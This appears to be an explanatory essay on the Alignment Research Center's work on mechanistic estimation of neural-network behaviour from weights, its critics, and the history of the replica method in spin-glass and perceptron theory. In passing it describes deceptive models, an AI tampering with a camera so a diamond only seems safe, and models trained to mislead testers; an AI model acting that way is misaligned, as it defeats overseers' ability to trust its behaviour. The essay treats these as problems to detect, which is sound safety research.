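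Surprise accounting doesn't require a proof, though the final explanation happens to be one. For a good cryptographic hash function, ARC expects that nobody can do better than treating the output as random. If a network has memorized its data and nothing shorter accounts for its answers, the best explanation is a lookup table.

ARC hopes to use gradient descent to find the explanation with the lowest total surprise while the network itself is training. Surprise will be harder to measure for a network than for the example. Each gate in the example has two equally likely forms, so the number of bits for each pattern is clear. A network's weights have no obvious list of alternatives, and the number of bits depends on which alternatives one assumes.

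### The no-coincidence conjecture

The search only makes sense if there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that apparent coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason if they are outrageous enough. Number theory offers some support. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians now have a heuristic argument for this, though it probably took many decades to find. The Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square tables of +1s and −1s, is a possible counterexample. Mathematicians widely expect it to be true, but researchers at ARC looked for a simple reason and could not find one.

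Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a version of the principle precise enough to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input, and the inputs and outputs are strings of 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For a circuit that behaves randomly, this would be a very unlikely coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too, so one expects about 2ⁿ cases. The probability of having none is about e to the power −2ⁿ, which is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. But it is easy to build a circuit with this property. For example, a circuit that only flips the last digit turns every input that ends in zeros into an output that ends in 1.

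The conjecture is that whenever P holds, there is a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, it is that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a short hint, such that every circuit with P has a hint that makes the program accept, while 99% of random circuits have no such hint. The hint only has to identify some structure that makes the coincidence much less surprising. It need not be a proof, because the program may also accept some circuits that lack P.

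The conjecture is unlikely to be refuted quickly. If every true statement of this type had a short proof, the checking program could verify those proofs, and the conjecture would follow as long as random circuits almost never have property P. A refutation would therefore have to show either that random circuits have P surprisingly often or that some of these true statements have no short proof, which would settle a famous open question. ARC's Jacob Hilton considers the first very unlikely, but says that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if it happened.

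ARC published the conjecture in 2025, and later discussion refined it but did not settle it. ARC's Eric Neyman reported experiments with small circuits of one suggested type, in which the reason for P was obvious. That is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence about large circuits, where a reason could be much harder to find. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* offers a proof that, given a further plausible assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms.

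Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a hint exists, and the hint may be extremely hard to find. Modern cryptography, for example, depends on structure that is easy to confirm with a key but practically impossible to discover without one. ARC hopes to avoid this difficulty by building the explanation step by step during training, while the network's structure is still forming. The conjecture also isn't directly about neural networks. One reader urged ARC to show that it implies the result ARC needs, and ARC has sketched a separate version about why trained transformers predict text so well.

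### Logic and statistics

Two of the most detailed criticisms come from people who worked at ARC. A mathematician who spent about three months there concluded that the project rested on a loose analogy. ARC's stated aim was a single language for proofs and statistical arguments, but he thought the examples showed only that simple statistical patterns occur in mathematics. Such patterns occur in many other places, including the coat colours of cats, without creating a need for a theory that joins statistics to each subject.

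He later withdrew his main criticism because he had come to see the role of the no-coincidence principle, the assumption that every surprising property of a circuit has a reason in its construction. For example, one circuit may always output zero because a component searches for counterexamples to a true theorem. Another may almost never output a particular string because a component scrambles its inputs like a hash function. A complete theory of such reasons has to include both proofs and statistical models, sometimes for the same circuit.

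The retraction was only partial. He still thinks that cryptography and the incompleteness of logic rule out the most ambitious versions of the project, and that ARC had not yet produced results strong enough to show that the field is fruitful. He also thinks the twin primes are a misleading introduction, and wants more work on particular systems and less on universal principles. This advice seems sound, because estimating how often one network fails doesn't require a theory of all mathematical reasoning, and a method that worked on a single class of networks would be better evidence that the field is fruitful than another general principle.

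### What a network cannot explain

The other critic was a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. His main objection concerns facts that a network has absorbed from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", and the full reason lies in American history. No explanation drawn from the weights can contain that history, so ARC's method has to treat some facts as given. But if it treats too many facts this way, it could also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given. ARC wants to explain this kind of behaviour because a deceptive model would show it too.

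A search for the best explanation might also go deeper than necessary. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without connecting them. If the search favors short explanations, it could continue until it finds gravity as the common cause, which might take more compute than training the model did. The search has to focus on whatever could conceal a danger, and he knew of no plan for directing it there.

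Explanations in terms of goals cause similar trouble. ARC wants to distinguish an AI system that protects a diamond from one that tampers with the camera so that the diamond only seems safe. "The system is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the behavior of both systems equally well. But banning such explanations entirely would rule out most of what people can say about a world full of purposeful agents. He put the chance that the full plan succeeds at close to zero, and reported that others at ARC usually put it at 10–20%.

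One ARC researcher replied that the strongest argument for the work does not depend on the full plan. If ARC could develop a formal framework well enough to apply it convincingly to neural networks, the framework would probably be useful for something, much as a complete understanding of a network's internals would be. After further discussion, he conceded that no realistic safety application can avoid the problem of facts absorbed from data. He still preferred to develop the formal theory first, because he expected a notion of explanation to make the problem more concrete, but he agreed to give both some attention in parallel.

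Another defender pointed out that gradient descent already involves a similar choice. A network has limited capacity, and training somehow determines which facts it memorizes and which it derives from something more general. A suitable measure of explanations might lead to the same division, treating a fact as given only where the network memorizes it. The critic was not persuaded, objecting that training only has to find weights that predict well, while ARC's search must reliably uncover deception even where doing so does not improve the predictions.

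This dispute does not arise for small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks, because their data contain no unexplained facts about the world. ARC has concentrated on such networks, and the critic said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several of them, each trained on a different task.

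## Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal than building a complete heuristic estimator. The goal is to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Researchers can test whether a method meets this goal, and ARC now has a method that meets it for wide networks with random weights.

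### The matching sampling principle

Suppose a network M turns each input x into a single number, and we want the average of that number over random inputs. If we average 1/ε² runs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of one run. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every type of network has an estimator G that does at least as well without sampling. G takes the network's weights θ and an explanation π of their structure, with π at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights. G must finish in about the time that 1/ε² runs would take, and its squared error must not exceed that of sampling. It must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

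In this form the conjecture is trivial, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore gave the network a second input, the context c, and asks for the average over x when c is random. The condition on the error becomes

E_c[ (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])² ] ≤ ε² E_c[ Var_x M(c, x) ],

where E_c averages over contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the mean and variance over x with the context held fixed. One explanation now has to serve for all contexts. If c has 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, far too many for π to list the answers.

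ARC supports the conjecture with the example of a circuit that has 100 binary inputs. By a simple argument, the circuit should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by testing takes about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that the difference must have a cause, which an explanation could state. Perhaps the output depends on only ten of the inputs, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Given an explanation that identifies those ten inputs, the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

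If the estimator had time for only 512 runs, it would test half the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. If the outputs follow no pattern, its expected squared error is about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. Because of cases like this, ARC claims only to match sampling in general. It hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

Wu and colleagues state a broader version, which they call bold. In this version, a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is also given the history of how training selected the weights. This would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play a game.

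### What counts as mechanistic

ARC has no definition of "mechanistic", but one of its researchers gives a working rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the network, its parts, and anything calculated from them.

ARC's earlier example, in which the estimator outputs 100/2ⁿ after getting 1 on a hundred inputs, follows this rule. The estimator may pick those inputs at random, as long as it does not extrapolate from them to the rest.

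The rule is clear enough in that example, but researchers may disagree about harder cases. Nobody can prove or refute the full principle until someone defines the term. But the requirements on time and error are precise, so researchers can try to prove that a particular algorithm meets them.

### Cumulant propagation through a ReLU layer

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues is a version of cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. The algorithm describes the signals in each layer by their cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order quantities that are zero for a Gaussian. It starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before.

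A very small network shows the steps. Take two independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, pass each through a ReLU, add the results and apply another ReLU:

y = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ).

Each of the first two ReLUs has an average output of 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The average of its square is 1/2, so the variance is

0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

The means and variances of independent signals add, so the sum has mean 0.798 and variance 0.682. In a larger network, the weight matrix and the previous means and covariances also determine the new ones exactly.

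The second ReLU requires an approximation, because its input is no longer Gaussian. The simplest choice is to treat it as a Gaussian with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, for which the average output is

μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ g(μ/σ),

where g is the standard Gaussian density and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value. With μ = 0.798 and σ = 0.826 this gives 0.871. The correct answer is 0.798, because the sum is never negative and the second ReLU leaves it unchanged. The Gaussian gives a probability of 17% to negative sums, which cannot occur, and replacing them with zeros raises the average.

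A first-order correction for the third cumulant, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, about halves this error. The sum's third cumulant is 0.653, and the correction lowers the estimate to 0.833. Wide layers need less correction, since a sum of many small random contributions is already close to a Gaussian.

Neurons that share inputs are also correlated. If the inputs to two ReLUs have variance 1 and correlation r, the covariance of the outputs is

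r/4 + r²/4π + smaller terms.

In a random network of width 256, the correlation r between two different neurons is typically around 1/16. The first term is then 0.0156 and the second only 0.0003, so the algorithm can drop every term after the first. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, and for r = 1 the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. Widening the network does not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate each neuron's variance separately, and make similar adjustments for higher cumulants in which one neuron appears several times. When they removed these adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

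Cumulant propagation resembles the physicists' expansion in 1/width. Both start from a Gaussian and add the lowest-order deviations from it, which shrink as the network widens. But the physicists' formulas describe typical random networks, while cumulant propagation uses the weights of a particular network at every step. For random networks of width n, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that falls as 1/nᴷ.

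The computation grows quickly with the order of the cumulants. At width 256, the third-order cumulants form a table of 256³ entries, or about 17 million. Wu and colleagues found a factorized form that gives the same final estimate, but its size grows only as the square of the width. At third order and above, this speeds up the algorithm by a factor proportional to the width.

### Results for wide random networks

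Running a network of width n and fixed depth once takes about n² operations, so sampling takes time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their basic algorithm takes time of at most this order, and that the factorized version takes only order n/ε² if ε² is at most of order 1/n². The proven advantage is therefore limited to fairly precise estimates. At width 256, ignoring constant factors, it applies only when sampling would need at least about 65,000 samples.

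The theorems give no result for a network of any particular width, so the researchers also ran experiments on ReLU networks. They used about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. The table separates what they proved from what they measured or conjectured.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Same error as sampling in time of order n²/ε² | Proved for random weights, fixed depth and polynomial nonlinearities |
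| Same error in time of order n/ε², for ε² at most of order 1/n² | Proved under the same assumptions |
| Squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with 2 hidden layers, and 10–100 times lower with 4, for equal computation | Measured at width 256 with ReLU |
| Squared error at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers | Conjectured, and roughly consistent with measurements |
| A suitable mechanistic estimator matches sampling on every network | Conjectured, with "mechanistic" undefined |

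With four hidden layers, the best versions sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed to reach the same error. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about ten. Networks with GELU or tanh activations gave similar results.

The algorithm has a larger advantage on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the signal exceeded 3, so that the average output was a probability. With about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the third-order version had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of roughly two in a million. It beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about two in a hundred million.

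*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* also points out that always answering "zero" gives a tiny squared error on a rare event, so relative error is the right measure here. Matching the accuracy of sampling is therefore not enough for estimating rare catastrophes, and the measured relative errors are more encouraging than the matching principle. However, a random network's signal passing a threshold is a particularly simple kind of rare event.

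Depth seriously limits the algorithm. If the conjecture about (L/n)ᴷ is right and the bound is tight, doubling the number of layers makes the squared error of the third-order version eight times larger, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. With eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm was worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. In narrow, deep networks, adding higher orders can make the estimate worse. The ratio of depth to width also limits Roberts and Yaida's expansion.

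Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take more wall-clock time than sampling, even when they need fewer arithmetic operations. Steps that account for a small share of the operations take most of the time, and ARC has made no serious attempt to optimize them. The slowness seems easier to fix than the problem with depth.

### A contest on deeper networks

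The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says that ARC's present methods break down as depth grows, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants may use any method to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed budget of computation. ARC strongly expects the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely.

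Some published entries from the first phase, which ended in July 2026, suggest instead that running the network on chosen or adjusted inputs works better than calculating from its weights. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that most of the effort behind the entry went into calculating from the weights, and concludes that this was a mistake. A misread table had made the analytic method appear to be winning. The final entry used random samples adjusted to have the right moments, and was 2.2 times better than the contest's ordinary sampling reference at equal computation. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than that reference, using the same carefully constructed set of inputs for every network.

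The second entry also shows why the missing definition matters. It uses no random sampling, so it passes a rough test that ARC has suggested for mechanistic methods, but it relies on a limited set of inputs to represent all the others, which the working rule forbids.

Other entries kept to the spirit of the challenge. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) propagates means, second moments and part of the third cumulants through 32 layers, and uses a trained correction for what this leaves out. In the second phase, at least one entry built on ARC's third-order algorithm.

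These write-ups are a poor guide to the submissions as a whole. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost none of them documented. The results are also stronger evidence against ARC's existing algorithms than against its principle. A network with 32 layers of 256 neurons is eight times as deep as the one on which cumulant propagation did so well, and the principle is only that a better method exists.

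### Other random problems

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies a similar approach to averages of products with many random factors. One example is the probability that a random vector has a non-negative inner product with each of k given vectors. This is also the probability that all k neurons in a ReLU layer are on at once. For two given vectors 60 degrees apart, the presumption of independence gives 1/4, but the true probability is 1/3.

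ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time. After each step it simplifies the running product, since an exact description would soon become too large to handle. Based on the distribution of the remaining factors, it keeps the information most likely to affect the final average. The method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on this problem and on counting the solutions of random logic formulas. It does less well on the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones.

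All these problems are random, so the estimator needs no explanation π. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights.

### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's AlgZoo, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, shows how much harder trained networks are than random ones. For the 32-weight model, which finds the second largest of three numbers, ARC's estimates of its accuracy roughly match sampling. For the 432-weight model, which does the same with ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, ARC has not managed this. Size is not the main obstacle, since Wu and colleagues can beat sampling on a random network with 327,680 weights.

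The researchers understand parts of the larger model. It reads its ten numbers one at a time and updates 16 neurons after each. One neuron stores approximately the largest of the earlier numbers, and another stores how far the newest number exceeds it. After reading 1 and then 3, for example, they hold about 1 and 2. Other neurons use these two to find the largest number when one is left out, which helps identify the second largest. The researchers used this idea to design by hand a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But they cannot match most of the trained model's neurons to those in their design, and 11 of the 16 remain largely unexplained. Their account also relies on approximations whose errors they have not dealt with.

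ARC has posed the 432-weight model as an open challenge and would regard a solution as a major breakthrough. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests creating many variants of the model by adding random noise to its weights, and comparing a method's average squared error on them with that of sampling.

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants matter most. But training can select weights that make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would discard them. ARC has studied this in networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the output weights. It plans to record the important quantities in the explanation π during training, and must then sum an infinite series built from them. Brute force works if the hidden layer is wide enough, and ARC had made partial progress on the harder cases by late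 2025.

For deeper networks, too, ARC would build the explanation during training. If this took as long as training, the whole process would take twice as long. One idea is for π to describe a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. The estimator could then treat a trained network much like a random one. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that is practically impossible to reverse.

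Wu and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of messages people send to a chatbot. ARC would sample real inputs to learn how they are distributed, but would reason mechanistically about the network rather than sample its behaviour. ARC justifies this difference by arguing that training may have shaped the model to mislead its testers, whereas nothing has shaped the data in that way. It has done little concrete work on handling real inputs so far.

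If these difficulties were solved, developers could use the estimates for training as well as testing. The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can lower an estimated loss instead of one measured on examples. ARC calls this mechanistic training. Its main attraction is that it could penalize failures that never occur during training. If a failure happens on one in a billion inputs and training uses a million, there is only about a 0.1% chance that the failure appears in training, but a good estimate from the weights would still include it.

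Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, training a small width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network, each with four hidden layers. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent with similar computation per step. They suggest the estimates may become less reliable once the small network is no longer random.

ARC has not yet announced a method that matches sampling on a deep trained network of any practical size. One of its researchers wrote in 2026 that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into an estimate, and that continued failure would be a bad sign. Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in the summer of 2026, acknowledges in *Returning to ARC* that the only way to predict how often GPT-5.6 solves a set of random mathematics problems is to run it. He thinks such behaviour very likely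 has an explanation, but sees less than a 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the model. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

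## Approximations with and without control of the error

Wu and colleagues conjecture a rate at which the error of cumulant propagation falls as the network gets wider. If they are right, one can calculate how much more accurate the method would be on a wider network. Physicists often use approximations without any such rate, and their record shows how far one can trust the results.

### What it means to control an error

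Suppose a theorist replaces a quantity Q with a simpler quantity A. The approximation is controlled if the theorist can name a small parameter ε, such as 1/n for a network of width n, and knows the rate p at which the error shrinks with it:

|Q − A| ≤ C εᵖ.

If we know only p, we can say how the error bound changes with width (doubling the width halves it if p = 1). We also need the constant C to calculate the bound for a particular network.

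An approximation is uncontrolled if nobody has a bound or a rate for its error. People trust it because it has agreed with experiment or with later proof. Many results fall in between, with a theorem showing that the error vanishes as n grows but giving no rate. The rate matters because errors of 1/n and 1/ln n both vanish, but at n = 1,000 the first is 0.001 and the second is about 0.14. The second doesn't fall below 0.01 until n exceeds 10⁴³.

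A formula may be accurate to three decimal places without any control of its error, and a valid error bound may be too loose to use. The advantage of control is that people can tell where a formula will fail before they measure anything, as they can with the expansion in 1/width for random networks.

### Which infinity

A theorist who lets a network grow without limit must also decide what happens to its other settings. Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and output

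f(x) = c Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

where the constant c shrinks as n grows. At the start the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output is about c√n. During training the neurons can all move in a helpful direction. If each moves by δ, the output changes by about cnδ. Training has to change the output by around 1, so δ must be about 1/(cn).

In the lazy limit, c = 1/√n and each neuron moves by about 1/√n, which is 0.01 at a width of n = 10,000 and tends to zero as n grows. In the rich, or feature-learning, limit, c = 1/n and each neuron moves by about 1 at any width.

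Both calculations are correct, but they follow different sequences of networks, and one finite network can belong to both. At a width of n = 10,000, c = 0.01 equals both 1/√n and 100/n. As the network widens, the first formula leads to the lazy limit and the second to a feature-learning limit, though one in which neurons move little. To determine which limit describes a very wide network, one therefore has to calculate how far its neurons will move.

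Depth raises the same problem. In a network with residual connections, theorists keep the signal finite as depth grows by shrinking each layer's contribution. Dividing it by the depth makes the signal change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing it by the square root of the depth makes the signal wander like a random walk. Simon and colleagues report that transformers in these two limits reach qualitatively different solutions, and that it is not yet clear which matters more.

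The order of limits can change the answer too. Suppose a dataset has P examples, each a list of N independent random numbers with variance 1. The eigenvalues of its covariance matrix determine how fast gradient descent learns a linear model in each direction. If N stays fixed and P goes to infinity, every eigenvalue tends to 1. If both grow with P = 4N, the eigenvalues spread from 0.25 to 2.25, however large the dataset becomes. If P stays fixed and N goes to infinity, almost all the eigenvalues are exactly zero. With a million numbers per example and four million examples, the first limit is wrong by more than a factor of two for some directions, even though N and P are both large.

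For neural networks, the number of weights and the amount of data behave like N and P. In the limit of infinitely many weights and a fixed dataset, a network can fit the data perfectly, so this limit cannot reproduce how the loss depends on model size. Developers of large language models increase data and weights together, so theories of these models probably need a limit in which both grow at a fixed ratio.

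The Discretization Hypothesis is the belief that practical networks are rough approximations to infinite ones. It doesn't specify which infinite network they approximate or how fast the error shrinks as they grow. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has made it precise or proved it, though little of the mathematical work on large models makes sense without it. They suggest that it may also cover the learning rate, batch size and dataset size.

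Large learning rates tend to steer training towards regions where the loss is less sharply curved, which can affect how well the network generalizes. This effect would refute the hypothesis only if nothing else had the same benefit, but theorists can often describe it as a penalty on curvature, which a developer could add to training with a tiny learning rate. The hypothesis is hard to refute in practice because a defender can always look for another substitute of this kind.

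### The replica method

The longest record of uncontrolled approximation relevant to learning comes from the physics of magnets. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a simplified model of a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms interact at random. It has N spins, each +1 or −1, and the energy

H = −(1/√N) Σ gᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs and each gᵢⱼ is a Gaussian random number. A positive gᵢⱼ lowers the energy when the two spins agree, and a negative one when they differ. No arrangement suits every pair. The problem is to find the lowest possible energy per spin when N is large. Training a network is similar, with weights in place of spins, random data in place of the couplings and the loss in place of the energy.

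Physicists start from the partition function Z, the sum of e^(−βH) over all arrangements, where β is one divided by the temperature. At low temperatures the arrangements with the lowest energy dominate the sum, so the average of log Z gives the answer. Averaging a logarithm is hard, but averaging powers of Z is easier, and the two are related by

E[log Z] = lim (E[Zᵏ] − 1)/k as k → 0.

The calculation then has four steps.

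1. Take k to be a positive whole number. Zᵏ then describes k copies, or replicas, of the magnet with the same couplings. Averaging over the couplings leaves a sum of terms that depend on the replicas only through their overlaps. The overlap of replicas a and b is Qₐᵦ, the average over all N spins of the spin in a times the same spin in b. Apart from a constant factor, each term is exp((Nβ²/2) Σ Qₐᵦ²), where this sum runs over pairs of replicas.
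2. Let N go to infinity, so that a single table of overlaps dominates.
3. Guess the form of this table, since nobody can search all the possibilities. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, is that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q.
4. Treat k in the resulting formula as an ordinary number and let it shrink to zero.

*Finite Size Corrections to Disordered Systems* (2015) lists the faults that keep this from being a proof. The values of a function at whole numbers do not determine it near zero. For example, sin(πk) is zero at every whole number but has slope π at k = 0, so adding it to E[Zᵏ] would shift the answer by π without changing any value from the first step. The identity also requires k to go to zero before N goes to infinity, but the calculation takes these limits in the opposite order, and its third step is a guess.

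The number of pairs of replicas, k(k − 1)/2, is negative when k is between 0 and 1, and physicists then switch from maximizing an expression to minimizing it. Mourrat remarks in *An informal introduction to the Parisi formula* (2024) that they offer little justification for this, except that the answer would otherwise be nonsense.

### An impossible entropy

With replica symmetry the method gives

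(log Z)/N = β²(1 − q)²/4 + E[log(2 cosh(β√q z))],

where z is a standard Gaussian and q solves q = E[tanh²(β√q z)]. At low temperatures q approaches 1 and β(1 − q) approaches √(2/π). Substituting this gives

(log Z)/N ≈ β√(2/π) − 1/(2π).

The coefficient of β is minus the lowest energy per spin, so that energy is about −0.798. The remaining term is the entropy per spin, which is 1/N times the logarithm of the number of lowest-energy arrangements. The formula gives −0.159, which for 100 spins would mean about a ten-millionth of an arrangement. This is impossible, because there is always at least one lowest-energy arrangement.

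Sherrington and Kirkpatrick noticed the problem themselves. According to *Low energy excitations of vector spin glasses* (2023), their simulations disagreed with the formula in the temperature range where the entropy was negative. *The Renormalization Group for Disordered Systems* (2013) recounts that some physicists blamed the exchange of limits. But in 1978 de Almeida and Thouless showed that the symmetric solution is unstable at low temperatures, which suggested that the error came from the guess in the third step.

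Panchenko notes in *Introduction to the SK model* (2014) that Talagrand later proved the symmetric formula for all k of at least 1. The formula fails only for k below 1, where the method uses it, so checking the whole-number cases would not have exposed the error.

In 1979 Giorgio Parisi divided the replicas into blocks and gave pairs in the same block a larger overlap. One level of blocks raised the zero-temperature entropy from about −0.16 to −0.01, according to *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass model in the presence of a random field* (2014). With infinitely many levels of nested blocks, the entropy was no longer negative at any temperature, and the lowest energy was about −0.763 per spin.

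### From Parisi's formula to a proof

It took 27 years to prove that Parisi was right. In 2003 Francesco Guerra found a way to change the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model gradually into a simpler one that can be solved exactly. The difference between the true free energy (essentially −log Z) and Parisi's expression keeps the same sign throughout the change. As *Replica Theory and Spin Glasses* (2014) explains, this makes Parisi's value a lower bound for every N. The average lowest energy per spin therefore cannot fall below about −0.763, which rules out the symmetric answer of −0.798. Michel Talagrand proved the matching upper bound for large N in 2006. *The ground state energy of the mean field spin glass model* (2008) derives a lower bound of −0.7833 without replicas, which also rules out the symmetric answer.

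These proofs confirm Parisi's answer without justifying his method, because they never take the number of replicas to zero. Panchenko says the original method "still remains a big mystery".

Talagrand's theorem also left the formula in the middle case, because it gives the limit but not the rate. *Quantitative Parisi formulas and fluctuations in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Aronow and Lopatto, 2026) now bounds the rate. For large N, the average lowest energy per spin exceeds its limit by between order N^(−11/12) and order N^(−2/3). At N = 1,000 these powers are about 0.002 and 0.01. The bounds rely on another recent preprint, though Aronow and Lopatto also prove a weaker upper bound of order N^(−1/2) without it. They do not calculate the constants, so the rates do not yet give a guarantee for a magnet of 1,000 spins.

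None of this covers a real spin glass, whose atoms interact mainly with their neighbours. *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes models with such interactions as still far less understood, with several competing pictures of their behaviour at low temperatures. Replacing such a model with the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model is itself an uncontrolled approximation.

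### How much a perceptron can store

Elizabeth Gardner brought the replica method to learning theory in 1987. A perceptron is a single neuron that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. Gardner asked how many random inputs with random labels a perceptron with N weights can classify correctly. This number divided by N is the perceptron's capacity.

Gardner's formula gives a perceptron whose weights can be any real numbers a capacity of 2 random patterns per weight. Requiring each input to clear the boundary by some margin lowers that capacity. Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved the formula in 2002, as *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) recounts. Their proof covers all margins of zero or more, where the problem is convex, meaning roughly that a mixture of two solutions is also a solution.

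The capacity is harder to calculate when the weights are restricted to +1 and −1. Gardner and Derrida's replica-symmetric calculation gave 4/π, or about 1.27, but a simple counting argument shows that this is too high. There are 2ᴺ choices of weights, and each classifies a random example correctly half the time. On average, 2^(N−M) choices therefore classify all M examples correctly, and this number is far below 1 once M exceeds N by more than a little. The capacity therefore cannot exceed 1. *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019) describes this contradiction and how Krauth and Mézard found a consistent prediction in 1989. They used entropy, which had also revealed the error in the magnet model by becoming negative, and placed the capacity at the point where the entropy of the solutions reaches zero, about 0.833.

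Mathematicians then needed decades to prove comparable results. By 1999 they had proved only that the capacity is below 0.996. A proof that it is below 0.847 followed in 2024, based on an argument that Krauth and Mézard had outlined. Ding and Sun showed in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that the capacity is at least 0.833, provided that an explicit function of one variable has its maximum where plots suggest. Huang proved in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) that it is at most 0.833, under a similar condition on a function of two variables.

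The evidence for both conditions came from ordinary computer arithmetic, which does not bound its rounding errors. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, claims to have verified them with interval arithmetic, which works like a network verifier's interval propagation. He found that some constants in an early version of Ding and Sun's paper fail this stricter check, and he supplied corrected ones. If the verification is right, the capacity of 0.833 is a theorem, but Shmalo says nobody has yet reproduced the verification independently or reviewed it.

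### Learning from a teacher, and learning over time

Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a more realistic version has a teacher network with unknown weights produce the labels, and a student tries to recover those weights. Barbier and colleagues (2019) proved the replica formulas for generalized linear models, in which each label is a fixed and possibly noisy function of a weighted sum of the inputs. The formulas give the lowest error that any method can reach, in the limit where the numbers of examples and weights grow in proportion. For a perceptron with weights of ±1, the error of the best possible student drops to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight, while the best known fast algorithm needs about 1.5.

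Replica symmetry is correct here because the student's prior is the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn. A sample from the student's posterior is then statistically indistinguishable from the teacher, which prevents the overlaps from splitting into blocks. If the student's model of the teacher is wrong, this argument no longer holds, and replica symmetry can break.

These results describe which weights fit the data, but not how training reaches them. Dynamical mean-field theory describes the training itself by replacing a huge number of interacting weights with one typical weight that moves under a random force. The force depends on the weight's earlier positions because gradient descent reuses the same examples, so a weight's position affects the other weights, which later affect it. The statistics of the force must agree with the motion of a population of such weights,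 so one has to solve for both together.

*Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (2023) says that the theory covers a wide variety of problems, but that its main drawback is how complex its equations are. The equations track how the weights at each step are related to the weights at every other step, and a run of 1,000 steps has about 500,000 such pairs.

Physicists first derived the equations of dynamical mean-field theory, and mathematicians have since proved them in a growing number of cases, including gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and similar methods on simple models with random data. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) extends the proofs to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*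 (2026) treats a continuous-time version of that algorithm.

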